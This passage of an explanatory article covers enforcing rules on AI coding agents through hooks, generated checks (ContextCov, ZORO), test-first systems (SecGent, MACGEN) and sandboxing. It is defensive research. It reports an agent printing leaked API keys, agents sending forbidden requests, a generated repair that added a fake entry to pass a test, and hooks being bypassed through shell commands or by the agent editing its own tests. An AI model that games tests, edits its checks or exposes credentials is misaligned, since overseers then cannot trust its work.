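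According to Anthropic's guide, a hook script blocks an action by exiting with code 2, and most other error codes let the action proceed. Pytest, a common Python testing tool, exits with code 1 when a test fails. A hook that only ran pytest would therefore let the agent finish with the leak in place, so the developer has to make the hook exit with code 2 when a test fails.

The team's server can run the same test again when the agent submits its change, and the repository can be set to block the merge until the test passes. This second run is useful because an agent that can edit the project may also be able to edit the hook or the test.

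This test covers only the download endpoint. If the agent later adds an endpoint that previews invoices, the developer needs either a second test or a single test that tries every address containing an invoice number.

### Hooks that block and hooks that remind

Claude Code can run hooks once per session, once per turn or on every tool call, according to Anthropic. A hook that runs before a tool call can cancel it and send the model the reason. One of Anthropic's example hooks blocks edits to protected files, and a team could use it to protect its security tests. A hook that runs after a tool call can report a problem but can't undo the action.

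Blocking hooks can miss actions they are meant to stop. For example, a hook attached to the file-editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. Developers can limit a hook to certain commands, but Anthropic calls that filter "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for firm restrictions.

Other hooks only repeat a rule, either by adding it to every user prompt or by restoring it after compaction. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose harness adds short reminders just before the model is likely to make a mistake, such as declaring the work complete with items left on its to-do list. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would use tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that moment.

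Since the model can still ignore a reminder, McMillan recommends adding automated checks on the finished code.

### Generating checks from a context file

Writing a check for every rule takes time. Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, presents a system that generates checks from a context file:

1. **Extract the rules.** The system keeps track of the headings above each rule, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites the rule as a sentence that makes sense by itself.
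2. **Sort them.** A model decides whether each rule concerns commands, patterns in the source code, the structure of the project or a design principle that requires judgment.
3. **Write the checks.** Claude Code writes a small Python program for each rule of the first three kinds, and review criteria for each design principle. Developers can read and edit the results.
4. **Enforce them.** The system intercepts forbidden commands, scans the code and maps which parts of the project depend on which. A language model judges the design principles, but its verdicts produce only warnings.

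When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the location of the problem, often with a suggested fix. For example, if the agent runs `npm run compile` in a project that forbids it, the command fails with a message that quotes the rule.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. A model wrote the context files from the projects' existing documentation and settings, and ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks. GPT-5.2 did the tasks in OpenCode with the context file alone, with ContextCov, or with Claude Opus 4.5 reviewing its changes against the file. With either kind of feedback, GPT-5.2 had up to five rounds of corrections.

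| | Context file alone | Model reviewer | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time spent producing feedback | None | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Average total time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The compliance comparison favors ContextCov because Sharma scored the changes with the same checks that had told its agent what to fix. The agent with only the context file never saw those checks. When the model reviewer judged the final changes, it found no problems in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the file alone. So agents can fix violations that a program reports, but it is less clear that ContextCov made them follow the context file better overall.

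The 50.3% for the model reviewer is also doubtful. The paper reports 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations both for ContextCov's checks of those changes and for the reviewer's own verdicts. The two sets of results are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one may have been copied by mistake.

The checks sometimes raised false alarms. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them.

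Enforcing the rules doesn't seem to have made the agent worse at fixing bugs. With ContextCov, it resolved 22 issues that it hadn't resolved with the file alone, and failed to resolve nine that it had. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but Sharma ran each task only once per method and didn't correct for making three comparisons. On average, tasks took 29% longer with ContextCov than with the file alone.

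ContextCov is better suited to rules about commands and code conventions than to most security requirements, because none of its checks tries to attack the finished software. The owner-only rule would probably go to the language-model judge, which can only issue warnings.

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the agent prove that it followed each rule. It attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. Before moving to the next step, the agent has to submit the code that satisfies each rule, along with unit tests. In an evaluation of 36 sessions, rule following rose from 51% to 80%. Because the agent supplies its own evidence, a developer still has reason to review it.

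### Writing tests, then repairing the code

Checking a rule about behavior usually requires running the software. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gave models functional and security tests for 31 small Python tasks and kept other tests hidden. Showing the tests before the model wrote any code raised the joint pass rate on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points, but lowered it in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

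They also returned failed tests to the model and let it revise its code up to twice. One form of this feedback turned 80 of 465 first drafts into working, secure solutions and broke none that already worked and were secure. But with or without feedback, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In the invoice example, code that deletes `../` from file names would pass a test that tries `../` but fail one that tries `....//`.

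Developers don't always have security tests to provide. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) introduces SecGent, which writes its own. SecGent first finds the five CWE entries most relevant to the task. One agent then writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists, and another writes the code without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the coding agent can try up to twice to repair the code. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the earlier code failed and still passes every test that the earlier code passed.

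MACGEN (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a security advisor, a coder and a reviewer. The reviewer is a language model that reads the code, and no functional or security tests run during generation. The table compares joint pass rates with both systems.

| System and benchmark | Model | Plain prompt | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecGent, CWEval | Four open models (average) | 51.7% | 71.6% |
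| SecGent, CWEval | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| MACGEN, CWEval | GPT-4o | 50.4% | 70.6% |
| MACGEN, BaxBench | GPT-5.1 | 35.7% | 51.5% |
| MACGEN, BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.4% | 61.2% |

Most of SecGent's gain came before any test ran. With Sonnet 5.5, 89.4% of solutions already worked and were secure without repairs, probably because the relevant CWE entries were in the prompt. The repairs mostly fixed broken features. Across all five models, repairs made 71 solutions both working and secure, and 66 of those had not worked before. The tests are therefore useful when security guidance leads models to write overly strict code.

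SecGent also did better than an ordinary coding agent. On 48 of the tasks, its joint rate was 93.3%, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 when the prompt asked for working and secure code. However, CWEval consists of single functions, so these results may not carry over to changes in a large project.

MACGEN's BaxBench gains with the newer models also came mainly from getting more applications to work. With Claude Sonnet 5, the functional pass rate rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, while the secure share of working applications rose only from 73% to 77%. With the same model, INDICT, an earlier system in which the agents share one long conversation, produced applications that were both working and secure 59.7% of the time, close to MACGEN's 61.2%. But running 25 Python tasks with GPT-4o cost $4.68 with INDICT and $0.91 with MACGEN.

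### Limiting the agent and limiting its software

An agent's permissions determine which files it can change, which commands it can run and what it can reach over the network. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), Codex and Claude Code both offer configurable permissions and sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

The filter in Dhuri's experiment blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent. In 45 runs with the neutral context file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the simulated service in seven, although the service itself refused three of them.

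Limits on an agent also have to cover the passwords and keys it can see. Dhuri accidentally left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. One agent printed all four while listing its settings, though no agent used another company's key.

Restricting the agent doesn't restrict the software it writes. An agent with no database access can still write code that connects to the database as admin. The code does no harm in the sandbox, but gets full access when it runs on a server that holds the admin password. Conversely, an agent may need broad permissions to create the restricted account that the invoice rule requires.

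The developer can enforce least privilege in the finished endpoint by giving the server only the restricted account's password. Code that tries to connect as admin then fails at once, and an ordinary feature test catches the problem. The restricted account still needs its own test, in case it has too many permissions.

### Rules that are hard to check

An ambiguous rule can be turned into more than one check. ContextCov chooses a strict reading, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm by rewording the rule, whereas a violation the check misses may go unnoticed. That is reasonable for package managers, but a strict access check can lock out legitimate users. If support staff also need to read invoices, for example, a literal "only the owner" check would block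 them.

Access rules are hard to check even when they are precise, because they may not be written in one place. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookstore application whose documentation lets publishers view their own books but doesn't define "own". The code sets each book's owner to the publisher's username. A comment elsewhere adds that one publisher may also view a book that belongs to someone else. A test based only on the documentation would miss this exception.

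Existing access policies aren't a reliable guide either. Mostofa and colleagues studied 228 repositories that use one of three specialized languages for access policies. Depending on the language, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the repositories' policies failed the language's own validation tool, which doesn't check whether a policy grants access to the right people.

Reparo, a system by Mostofa and colleagues, has one model write a new policy from the code, comments and documentation, while a different model writes test requests from the same material. The policies gave the expected answer on 98.2–99.6% of the tests in one language but only 76.3–80.2% in another. They warn that agreement between a policy and the tests doesn't prove the policy is right, since both models may misread the same evidence.

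Code and checks are more likely to share mistakes when one model writes both, as Codex did in Dhuri's study. SecGent reduces this risk by writing the tests before the code, but both of its agents use the same model. Of its 291 accepted repairs, 11 turned working, secure solutions into failures. In one case, the task was to list a directory's contents, and the generated test wrongly expected the directory's own name in the list, so the repair added a fake entry to pass the test.

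In *AutoCedar* (2026), a human reviewer approves the intended access rules before a model writes the policy, and those rules stay fixed while the system checks the policy against them. For the invoice endpoint, the reviewer would have to decide whether support staff may read invoices, because that is a company decision that can't be made by running tests.
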